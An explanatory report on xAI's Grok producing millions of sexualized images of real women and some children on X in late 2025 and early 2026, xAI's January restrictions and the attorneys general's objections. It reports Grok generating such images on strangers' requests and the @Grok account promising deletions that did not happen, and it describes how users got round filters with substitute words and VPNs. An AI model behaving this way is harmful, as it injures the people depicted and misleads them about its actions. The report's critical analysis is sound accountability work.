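# xAI's January 2026 changes to Grok's image tools and why 35 attorneys general found them insufficient

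## Grok, X and the sexualized images of December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is a chatbot that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released in November 2023. It can also make images and short videos, and is available both as a separate app and within X, formerly Twitter. In late December 2025, X users began using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized images. They made so many that authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began to investigate. xAI restricted the image tools on 9 and 14 January 2026. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general of US states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI, saying that these steps might not have solved the problem and asking what more it would do.

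A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. *Consumer Protection 101*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), calls attorneys general the primary enforcers of their states' consumer laws. They can investigate a company, demand its records, and sue it for penalties or for a court order to change its conduct, but a letter like the one of 23 January does not by itself require a company to do anything.

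Grok and X had the same owner. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings from an inquiry under Canada's private-sector privacy law, reports that xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network, were both under one holding company from 28 March 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the parent of that holding company on 2 February 2026. The North Carolina Department of Justice's announcement of the attorneys general's letter, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026), says more simply that xAI "owns both". For practical purposes that is right, so one group of companies controlled both the software that made the images and the site where they appeared.

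### The routes to an image

Users could get an image from Grok in four ways, which differ in who sees the result. The table follows the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's description.

| Route | What the user does | Where the image appears |
|---|---|---|
| @Grok account (run by xAI) | Tags @Grok in a post or reply on X | In the thread, public by default |
| "Edit image" button on X | Clicks the button on a picture in X, including other people's | On grok.com, where the user can download it or post it to X |
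| Grok on X (provided by X Corp.) | Opens the chatbot tab inside X | In the user's own chat; others need a link |
| Standalone Grok (run by xAI) | Opens the Grok website or mobile app | In the user's own chat; others need a link |

All four used the same image generator, Grok Imagine. It replaced an older xAI model in July 2025 and was better at preserving a person's face from the source photograph, which is useful for most edits but makes sexualized ones more harmful.

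### What counts as an intimate image

Nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) are sexual or intimate images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. People disagree about what counts as "intimate". The attorneys general include pictures of people in bikinis, underwear or suggestive poses, but many statutes do not. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms, argues for the broad definition in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). It says that the harm begins well before an image is "sexually explicit", and that using AI to remove a Muslim woman's hijab from a picture can also cause it.

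Many requests to Grok fell in this disputed zone. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) analyzes some 50,000 image-generation conversations on X and sorts the offending requests by type (one request can be of several types). About 60% asked for more revealing clothes, 54% for a sexualized outfit and 42% for less clothing or more nudity. Others asked for a change of pose, sheerer fabric or larger body parts. A rule against nude pictures would not have covered many of these requests.

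Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of minors. In most US states, the definition includes images that AI has generated or altered, so an image can qualify even if no child was abused in front of a camera. A nudify tool is software that alters a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear undressed. Such tools existed for years before Grok could edit images, mostly as obscure apps and websites.

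### From "remove her clothes" to the surge

xAI gave Grok its image functions in stages. Users of Grok on X could generate pictures from August 2024, at first with another company's model. In March 2025 the @Grok account began to make images from text, and about a month later it began to edit images too.

Within weeks, people were replying to women's photographs on X with the words "remove her clothes", and Grok's account answered with a picture of the same woman in a bikini or lingerie. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed the practice, and Maiberg (2025) reported her discovery on 6 May for the news site 404 Media in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*. Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, put the number of users at that point in the dozens and noted that the practice seemed to have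 caught on first in Kenya. Grok rejected requests for full nudity.

Spicy mode, which news coverage often confuses with the bikini edits, was a separate setting in Grok Imagine for sexually explicit content, introduced in August 2025. Fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety groups described it in Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), a letter of 14 August to attorneys general and federal authorities. "Spicy" was one of four options for turning a generated picture into a video. xAI offered it first to paying users and from 7 August to everyone, behind an age check that on phones asked for a year of birth with 2000 already filled in.

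When the groups tested it on 11 August, Grok Imagine did not offer the spicy option for photographs of real people that users had uploaded. This gave some protection, but the generator could still produce a lookalike from scratch. A reporter for The Verge had got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first try, without asking for nudity. The groups also warned that xAI could lift the limit on uploaded photographs at any time, and that a "torrent" of nonconsensual deepfakes would follow. Deepfakes did appear in large numbers four months later, though the public ones came through the @Grok account and mostly showed people in swimwear or underwear.

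On 23 and 24 December X added the "Edit image" button. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes how it worked: a user hovered over any picture, clicked the icon, typed the change and had the result in seconds. The person who had posted the picture got no notice and had no way to opt out. Musk advertised the feature on 25 December. Three days later the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualized attire. (The apology was itself text from the @Grok account and tells us little about what the company was doing, but X Corp. later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it began its own inquiry the same day.)

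Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, and many other reporters linked the flood of sexualized images to the new button. The timing fits, but it is less clear how the button would have caused the flood. The button sent users to grok.com, while the images that caused alarm were replies from the @Grok account, which had been able to edit pictures since the spring. The button may mainly have made more people aware of that existing feature.

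*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), gives figures that suggest Musk's own posts also publicized the feature. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. The @Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days that began with them. The button was already live for most of the first period, so it is unlikely to explain the increase alone. Musk's posts and the trend's own momentum probably both contributed, but the totals don't show how much each did.

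### Why a public reply is worse than a private app

On X, users could ask Grok for a sexualized image of a woman by replying publicly to her own post. The @Grok account posted the result in the same thread, where she and her friends, colleagues and followers could see it. One short request was enough to both create the image and publish it. With an ordinary nudify app, a user uploads a photograph and then decides whether to show the result to anyone, so the woman pictured may never find out.

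Maiberg had seen this in May 2025. He granted that the usual undressing apps are more exploitative because they produce full nudes, but he thought Grok's version was "particularly bad" because anyone could use it and the altered picture often appeared under the woman's own photograph.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report on the matter, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. People therefore normally used @Grok by summoning it under someone else's post. These percentages do not measure abuse, because they cover every sort of request, including plain questions, and only about a quarter of requests, or somewhat more, asked for an image.

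Other users could also make requests under someone's post. In one case Bouchaud documented, a teenager posted a picture of herself and asked for a harmless edit. Other users replied asking for revealing clothing and an explicit sexual pose, and Grok's account produced all the images they requested.

Maddie, a 23-year-old pre-med student, told Bloomberg that she had posted a photograph of herself and her boyfriend at a bar (published in The Star as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, 2026). On New Year's Day she found that one stranger had asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and that another had asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X but got no response. Some women argued with Grok in the comments. It often apologized and promised to delete the picture, but in many cases the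 picture stayed up because the chatbot's replies were not moderation decisions. A costume performer who goes by Mikomi posted a notice that she did not consent and tried blocking the account, but neither worked.

*Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (Axios, 2026) points out that X's public feeds display what users of other tools may well be making in private, so part of what made Grok look unique was that everyone could see its output. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Within days, the @Grok account had posted many times as many sexualized images. But a still picture of someone in a bikini is not equivalent to a sexual deepfake video, and nobody has counted what the private apps produce and never publish.

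### How many images

Grok's replies were public, which made them so damaging but also let outsiders count them. Four groups did so systematically, and officials cited their results. North Carolina's attorney general cited the New York Times figures when he announced the letter, while the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) used a figure of 6,700 images an hour from another source. The two sources did not measure quite the same quantity.

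Conger and colleagues got their total of 4.4 million images, covering 31 December to 8 January, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They then ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images that contained women, the other classified images as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women, counting an image as sexualized if the second model flagged it. The estimate excluded images of men and children.

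The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated over the 11 days from 29 December. Musk had sued the group in 2023 over its research on X; a court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group counted an image as sexualized if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. The definition applied to men, women and children. An AI tool sorted the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualized images (65%) and 101 that probably showed children, which scale up to about 3 million and 23,000 respectively.

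Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analyzed the images Grok's account posted over one day, 5 to 6 January. By her count, reported by The Star, the account posted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour, while the other top five sites for such material averaged 79. She estimated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized.

Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and had a Google model describe each one. The model found people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images agreed with the model's results. Bouchaud did not estimate a total.

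| Estimate | Period | Images covered | Share sexualized | Sexualized images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec–8 Jan (216 hours) | 4.4 million | At least 41% (women only) | About 8,400 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan (264 hours) | 4.6 million | 65% (anyone) | About 11,400 |
| Oh | 5–6 Jan (24 hours) | No total given | 85% | About 6,700 |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Sample of 20,000 | 53% (minimal attire) | No estimate |

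The gap between 8,400 and 11,400 an hour comes almost entirely from different definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images of men and children as well as women, and any swimwear was enough for an image to qualify. Its time window lowers its hourly rate because it includes two days before the surge. Applying its 65% share to the New York Times' nine days gives about 13,200 an hour.

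Oh reports the highest share of sexualized images but the lowest hourly rate, so a strict definition cannot explain the low rate. If her 85% share holds for the same 24 hours, the account posted about 7,900 images an hour in total, compared with an average of more than 20,000 in the New York Times data. Either that day was slow or, more likely, her collection caught only part of the output. In that case, 6,700 an hour is a minimum rather than a competing estimate of the same total.

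Bouchaud's and The New York Times's shares are close when put on the same basis. If 53% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed people in minimal attire and 81% of those people were women, then about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire. The New York Times found 41%, using different models and a mostly later period. This is decent evidence that the classifiers were detecting the same thing, and the estimate of "several thousand an hour, for more than a week" seems reliable.

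None of these counts measured consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not look at the prompts, so its 3 million includes images of invented people and presumably of users who, like Musk, wanted to see themselves in a bikini. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* did try to isolate nonconsensual intimate imagery, and found it in only about 3% of image-generation conversations. That figure counts conversations and uses a stricter test, so comparing it with 41% or 65% does not show that the January figures are inflated. But it is a reason not to read "3 million sexualized images" as 3 million victims, or even as 3 million violations.

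The figures for children need the most care. Bouchaud's 2% covers people who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. He reviewed those roughly 400 images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of his full sample. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 101 images are 0.5% of its sample. Because that count is so small, sampling error alone could put its estimate of 23,000 off by about 4,500 in either direction, and misjudging ages from faces could add further error. Even the low end of that range is appalling, but no sampling exercise has established how many of the images meet a legal definition of CSAM.

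All four counts cover only what the @Grok account posted in public. They leave out the images that people made in standalone Grok and kept or shared elsewhere, which seem to have been worse. AI Forensics describes full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than anything typical of X. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection watchdog, found sexual imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok Imagine, after users of a dark web forum had boasted of making such pictures with it. The analysts assessed the imagery as criminal under UK law (*AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says*, 2026). The Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked xAI how many harmful or nonconsensual deepfakes standalone Grok had generated, and the company replied that it had no reliable way to tell.

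## What xAI changed in January 2026, and where each change applied

### The paywall of 9 January

xAI began restricting Grok's image tools around 8 January, the date on which the two largest counts of Grok's images end. The @Grok account stopped making pictures for people who did not pay and instead sent a stock reply, "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers," with a link for signing up. Gold (2026), in *After 'digital undressing' criticism, Elon Musk's Grok limits some image generation*, reported that the change happened overnight between Thursday 8 and Friday 9 January, and the companies later gave the Privacy Commissioner of Canada the earlier date. Until then, anyone on X could use the image tools free within daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A subscription cost $8 a month, according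 to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*.

The paywall applied only to people who tagged @Grok in a post. The "Edit image" button and standalone Grok still worked for every user. TechSpot (2026) noted that a long press on a picture in X's phone app opened the same editor. Free users could no longer have @Grok post an altered photograph in a woman's thread, but they could still make the same picture with the button, download it and post it there themselves. The extra steps probably put some people off, and the picture would appear under the user's own name instead of Grok's.

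Reports differ on how well the paywall worked. Social Media Today reported that some non-paying users said they could still generate images over the following weekend. Bouchaud, who led AI Forensics' counts, said in WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* that only verified accounts, which pay, had been able to generate images on X since 9 January. But in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*, a reporter reached the image generator with a free account through the Grok tab inside X nearly a week later. Both can be right if Bouchaud was looking at public posts, because a picture made in the Grok tab stays in the user's own chat.

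The companies later told the Privacy Commissioner that on 8 January xAI had also stopped the @Grok account from answering prompts that would produce sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people, a change they had not announced at the time. Reports from those days appear to conflict with this. After the paywall went up, 404 Media wrote that subscribers could still tag Grok under pictures of women and girls and ask it to alter them. According to *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* (Peters, 2026), The Telegraph reported only on Tuesday 13 January that prompts like "put her in a bikini" no longer worked. Perhaps xAI switched on a weak filter on 8 January and tightened it over the next few days. The block was at least partly in place before X announced it.

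### What X announced on 14 January

X's @Safety account posted the announcement late on Wednesday 14 January, so it came from the social network rather than from xAI, which runs both the @Grok account and standalone Grok. X opened with its "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, nonconsensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, then listed the new rules under two headings, "Updates to @Grok Account" and "Geoblock update".

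Under the first heading, X said it had introduced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction applied to all users, including paying ones. Reporters took the phrase to mean edits that put people into bikinis, and nothing suggests that X meant anything else, though read literally it could also describe photographs of people already wearing them.

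This edit block had no geographic limit. X attached the condition about illegality only to the geoblock. Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) nevertheless described the edit block as geographically limited, as did the title of a response from SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) presented the measures as a curb on Spicy mode, which the new rules did not mention.

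X applied the edit block to the @Grok account but not to the Grok tab, the "Edit image" button or standalone Grok. Its wording covered only clothing, so it did not address requests to put a fully dressed woman into a sexual pose, although the attorneys general count suggestive poses as intimate images. The block also applied only to edits of photographs that users supplied, not to images generated from written descriptions.

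Editing and generation put different people at risk. Editing requires only a photograph, so anyone who has posted one is exposed. Grok can generate a recognizable new picture of a named person only if it learned what that person looks like from its training data, which mostly means celebrities and politicians. The Taylor Swift videos of August 2025 were generated this way, so a block on editing would not have stopped them.

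X then repeated that only paying subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account. X said this would make it easier to hold people who abused the account accountable. The paywall should no longer have affected bikini edits, because @Grok was supposed to refuse them for everyone, but it still limited who could generate images or make any edits that got past the block.

X said that it now blocked users from generating "images of real people in bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever such images are illegal, both through the Grok account and "in Grok in X", meaning the chatbot tab. This geoblock covered one more route than the edit block and applied to new pictures as well as altered ones, but only in some countries or states.

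X did not list the places where the geoblock applied. The United Kingdom was one, according to TechSpot, and users there who requested a blocked image received the message "Unfortunately I can't generate that kind of image." A law against creating nonconsensual intimate deepfakes was coming into force there that week. Earlier on 14 January, Musk had said that Grok's principle was "to obey the laws of any given country or state", which suggests that X could also have applied the geoblock to individual US states. Yet on 15 January the Associated Press got images of people in bikinis from a free account based in California. X may have thought such images were legal there, or the reporters may have used a route that the geoblock did not cover.

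The word "generate" is also ambiguous. X's paywall rule distinguished creating images from editing them, but its geoblock rule mentioned only generating them. If the geoblock didn't cover edits, users could still have altered photographs in the Grok tab, even in Britain. It is more sensible to read the rule as covering edits, since the model also generates edited photographs, and the refusals in Britain are consistent with that reading.

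Whichever reading is right, a geoblock depends on where the user is, and the person in the picture may be elsewhere. It would not have protected a woman in London from someone using the Grok tab in a country where the image was legal. X also did not say whether it would hide pictures made lawfully abroad from British users.

### Removal and reporting

The rest of the announcement dealt with enforcement and mostly restated existing policy. X said it removed "high-priority violative content", including CSAM and nonconsensual nudity, and reported accounts seeking child sexual exploitation material to law enforcement "as necessary". It would permanently suspend accounts "where appropriate". The updates did not change X's safety protocols, according to TechTRP's *X Announces Safety Updates, Geoblock Restricts Users From Generating Images Of People* (2026), and all AI prompts and generated content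 still had to follow the X Rules.

Those rules cover posts on X, including those by the @Grok account. xAI's own acceptable use policy covers pictures made in standalone Grok and shared outside X. That policy prohibits sexualizing children and depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner", a phrase that might not cover a picture of a woman in a bikini.

Some enforcement had begun before the announcement. The companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had searched for offending Grok images and prompts from 28 December, and again in early January, and had acted against the users responsible. X Corp. also said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII after reports from users in Canada. That is far below the global estimates, but it excludes reports from other countries and posts that nobody reported.

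The figures involving children are larger. US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Fernández (2026), a government affairs executive, wrote in a letter of 22 April to US Senator Charles Grassley that xAI had filed over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 more since the start of 2026. The 2025 total shows that reporting was already routine before the January announcement. NCMEC had told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked details the police could use, and by 10 January xAI had resubmitted those on 28,255 users. The totals do not separate pictures Grok made from pictures or requests users supplied, so they cannot show how much CSAM the image tools produced.

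### Standalone Grok

X's announcement listed restrictions for "the Grok account" and "Grok in X", but none for the Grok website or app. An X spokesperson said to WIRED that their understanding was that the geoblock covered "both its app and website", which most naturally means X's own app and website. xAI did not immediately answer WIRED's questions.

The companies described a broader change to the Privacy Commissioner. They said that on 14 January xAI extended the measures it had introduced for @Grok on 8 January to all users of Grok on X and standalone Grok. If so, this was the widest-reaching change of the month, and it is odd that X left it out of an announcement meant to calm several governments. Reporters who tried standalone Grok the next day could still get such images from it. The discrepancy may be partly a matter of definition, since the companies' account concerned "sexualized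 deepfakes" and xAI may not have counted an image of a woman in a bikini as one.

### How such a block can work

X did not explain its "technological measures". *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026), a letter from X to a committee of the British House of Commons, describes xAI's safeguards only in broad categories. It lists training the models to decline harmful requests, system prompts (standing instructions) that tell them when to refuse, and filters on inputs and outputs. A block on bikini edits might use these in a fairly standard way.

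The system can begin by screening the request. A list of forbidden words will catch "bikini" but not the substitutes people invent. The companies told the Privacy Commissioner that users had got around their earlier safeguards with innocuous words such as "paint" and "floss". A classifier, a model trained to score how likely a text is to break a rule, handles paraphrase better but still misses some requests and blocks some harmless ones.

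The system then has to determine whether the picture shows a real person. For an uploaded photograph, the cautious approach is to treat every photorealistic person as real. That also stops people from altering pictures of themselves, since the software can't verify who has consented. For a text request, the system can check for names, but a user may describe a celebrity without naming her.

Finally, another classifier can examine the finished picture and withhold it if it looks too revealing, which catches requests that seemed innocent in writing. Someone has to set the threshold, and a strict one will also block ordinary beach photographs. Companies can also compare images with hash lists, which contain digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and xAI said it does this. But these fingerprints identify pictures that investigators have already seen, so they are little use against one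 Grok has just made.

A geoblock also checks the user's location, usually from their internet address. A virtual private network (VPN) can defeat this check by routing the connection through another country.

xAI did not disclose which of these methods it used for the January block, how it recognized a real person or how often the filters failed. It later told the Privacy Commissioner that it was developing and testing a better system, one that would consider the context of a user's prompts. This suggests that the January filters judged each request more or less in isolation, though xAI did not say so.

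### One photograph, four routes

The table shows what the rules known to users at the time allowed when a user asked Grok to edit a public photograph of a clothed adult to put her in a bikini. "Nothing said" means that neither X nor xAI had announced a restriction for that case. The 8 January column covers the hours before the paywall. The 8 and 10 January columns do not vary by location because the geoblock did not yet exist.

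| Route | User | 8 January | 10 January | 15 January, where the image is legal | 15 January, where it is illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | Free | Open, with daily limits | Closed by paywall | Closed by paywall and edit block | Closed by paywall, edit block and geoblock |
| @Grok account | Paying | Open | Open | Closed by edit block | Closed by edit block and geoblock |
| "Edit image" button | Free or paying | Open | Nothing said | Nothing said | Nothing said |
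| Grok on X | Free or paying | Open | Nothing said | Nothing said | Closed by geoblock, if "generate" includes edits |
| Standalone Grok | Free or paying | Open | Nothing said | Nothing said | Nothing said |

It is unclear whether "Grok in X" included the "Edit image" button, because the button sent users from X to grok.com.

In places where the image was legal, free users could no longer ask the @Grok account for it from 9 January, but they kept their other options, even after the announcement five days later. Paying users in the same places could ask @Grok until the edit block took effect, and then had the same remaining options as everyone else. The user's location affected this request only in Grok on X.

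On 15 January, no announced rule prevented a paying user from asking @Grok for a new picture of a famous singer in a bikini where the image was legal. X had blocked such edits to photographs everywhere, but had blocked new pictures only where they were illegal.

Where xAI had announced no restriction, the tools generally stayed open. Gold reported on 9 January that the button and standalone Grok were free to use. They still were on 10 January, and on 15 January the Associated Press confirmed that both still offered editing to free users. A reporter for The Verge later found that the Grok website would alter photographs for someone without an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. That undercuts X's argument for the paywall, because it is hard to hold users accountable without knowing who they are. In its privacy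 assessment, xAI had foreseen misuse by people who were not logged in, and its answer was to limit how many requests they could make.

### Later changes to who could use the tools

X Corp. issued stricter internal guidelines to its safety staff on 16 and 22 January but gave the Privacy Commissioner no details of them. The next change that users noticed came in March, when xAI put Grok Imagine behind a paywall too. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* reported that around 20 March, people without a subscription began to see demands to upgrade, even on new accounts. Some subscribers also complained that xAI had cut their quotas by up to 80%, leaving them about ten videos every eight hours.

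xAI issued no official statement at first. The @Grok account blamed a "quota glitch", but an xAI employee then confirmed on X that Grok Imagine would be for subscribers only "in the near term". The reason given was growth in the number of users, according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026), and Musk had said earlier that free access would last only for a limited time.

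xAI presented the same restriction to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada as a safeguard, listing the ban on free users alongside better detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and of images of minors. Its public explanation cited limited computing power and did not mention abuse, though the two reasons could both be true. The ban applied to the Imagine tab of standalone Grok, but free users could still make a limited number of images in the Chat tab.

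## xAI's case for its approach

Musk and X defended the January measures in a few posts by Musk and in the announcement of 14 January. Reporters who asked xAI for comment around the turn of the year got an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". The company, by then SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave its fullest defence on 23 November 2026, when Oregon and Virginia sued it over Grok's images. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes that statement at length. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) contrasts its solemn tone with Musk's first response in January, when he laughed at the pictures.

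### Blaming the user

Musk first argued that the blame lies with whoever types the request. People who make illegal content with Grok, he wrote, "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". DiResta and Szóka (2026) quote the line in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, a hostile but careful essay on Musk's defence. An X spokesperson soon repeated the warning and extended it to anyone "prompting" Grok. On 14 January Musk added that Grok makes images only when a user asks.

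Holding users responsible is a reasonable place to start. The user picked the woman, found her photograph and wrote the instruction, often to humiliate her. People don't usually blame a camera's maker for what a customer photographs, and punishing abusers may deter others. The company has also acted on this principle. X suspended some users in January, and in July xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate CSAM. At the time, xAI was itself facing suits arguing that the company was responsible (Stanciuc, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026; Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026). By late November it had brought at least three federal suits against users (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI*, 2026).

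The trouble is the comparison with uploading. Someone who uploads an illegal picture already has the picture. In the typical January case the user had an ordinary photograph and a one-line request; xAI's model made the sexualized version, and an account that xAI runs published it. Photo-editing software would be a closer comparison, but its maker doesn't do the drawing or post the result under the victim's own photograph. (DiResta and Szóka think the difference also matters to the company's legal immunity.)

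xAI also decided how readily Grok would comply. Virginia's complaint, as AsiaOne reports it, cites instructions for Grok that the company itself had published. They told the model to "assume good intent" and advised that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a minor. Assuming good intent is a sensible rule for most questions people put to a chatbot. It is a bad rule for a stranger's request to undress someone in a photograph.

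In its November statement, the company described the culprits as people "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The code words that users shared show that some were. But the prompt "put her in a bikini" did not circumvent any safeguard, and it worked until at least 8 January.

The attorneys general do not dispute that users are to blame, but they do not think acting against users is enough. They acknowledged the role of "bad actors" in their letter, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, and demanded, among other things, that xAI act against the users who had made the images. Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's attorney general and one of the letter's lead authors, called the users' behavior "all too predictable" and said xAI should have dealt with it before releasing the feature. The scale of the problem supports his criticism,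 since three lawsuits are very few compared with the thousands of sexualized images an account was posting every hour. Musk's warning also covered only illegal content, and in many places a fake picture of an adult in a bikini was legal.

### Making abusers traceable

X's stated reason for keeping the paywall follows from the argument that the user is to blame, because the paywall helps X identify the user. Subscribers give X payment details, which are harder to fake than an email address, and knowing that X could give those details to the police may deter misuse.

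How much this helps depends on what the companies do with the information. According to Silverman's summary of Oregon's complaint, investigators could at first act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI had sent to NCMEC. Most of those reports predate the paywall, and xAI later resubmitted some. Still, a company that rests its case on catching offenders should not have been sending reports that were mostly unusable at first.

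Tracing also comes too late to protect the woman in the picture. Virginia's lawyers objected more harshly that the paywall did not stop the images but "simply made that generation profitable." That overstates the problem, because at $8 a month X can't have earned much from people who subscribed only for this, and shutting out free users probably did reduce what the @Grok account posted. But for several days X charged for a function it knew people were abusing, when it could have switched the function off. DiResta and Szóka recall that when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, which Musk condemned as "insane", Google disabled image generation until it had a fix.

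The routes that stayed free weaken the argument further, because the paywall could identify only those abusers who chose to pay.

### Following each country's law

Musk wrote on 14 January, in a post TechRadar printed, that Grok refuses anything illegal and follows the law of whatever country or state it is operating in. There is a reasonable case for this principle, which underlies the geoblock. Adults may lawfully make and look at sexual images in much of the world, and countries set different limits. If a company applied the strictest country's law everywhere, that country's legislature would in effect be deciding for everyone else. A worldwide ban would also stop harmless uses, such as a woman creating an image of herself in a bikini or a cartoonist depicting a president in one.

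However, even before January, X had a worldwide standard based on consent that was stricter than the law in many places. DiResta and Szóka point out that the X Rules prohibit content that "sexually objectifies an individual without their consent", wherever the user lives. X had also joined StopNCII, which lets people submit a digital fingerprint of an intimate image that participating companies agree to block. In some countries, the geoblock still allowed Grok to make pictures that X's own rules arguably forbade anyone to post.

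The argument also conflates two kinds of adult content. The freedom to make erotic pictures of invented people, or of oneself, is worth defending. But the geoblock concerned pictures of real people, and a worldwide block on sexualized images of them would still allow images of invented people. It would also stop people from making such edits to photographs of themselves, which is a real but small drawback. X accepted that drawback on 14 January, when it stopped the @Grok account from making bikini edits in every country. X thus gave up the principle that only local law should decide, at least for the route that had caused the most outrage.

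By November the company had stopped relying on the principle, at least in public. It said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and it attached no condition about where the user is. Because the statement covered only "explicit" images, the company could say this sincerely and still allow images of people in swimwear.

### Censorship and double standards

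On 9 January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that all options were on the table, which people took to include banning X. Musk replied the next day that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". He also described calls to restrict Grok as an effort to "suppress free speech". According to Social Media Today, his main refrain was that other apps can do the same things but regulators pursue them less vigorously.

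Musk was right that the problem is much wider than Grok. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), which is largely unsympathetic to him, mentions a Wisconsin man whom prosecutors charged in May 2024 with making thousands of realistic AI images of minors and advertising them on Instagram and Telegram. Banning a whole social network over one feature would also silence a great deal of unrelated speech. DiResta and Szóka concede this in discussing three Democratic senators' request that Apple and Google remove X and Grok from their app stores, but they add that X could quickly have got its apps restored by suspending image editing until it had fixed the problem.

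The main reply to Musk's charge of censorship is that the word can mean three things: that someone has removed speech, that a government has broken the law on free speech, or that a removal offends the values behind that law. Blocking Grok from undressing strangers in images is censorship in the first sense, as is deleting spam, but not in the second when a private company imposes the block on its own product. Whether it is censorship in the third sense is debatable, though Musk used the word as if he had already settled that. The reply works well against the idea that Grok's own restrictions amount to censorship, but less well for Starmer's threat, where Musk's complaint had more substance because the threat came from a government.

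The claim of double standards is weaker, because officials were pursuing other companies too. San Francisco's city attorney had sued the developers of a nudify app. Jeff Jackson, the North Carolina attorney general who helped lead the letter to xAI, had pressed search engines, banks and payment platforms in 2025 to stop people from making or profiting from deepfake NCII, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. On 12 January, two days after Musk's complaint, Britain announced plans to ban nudify apps generally.

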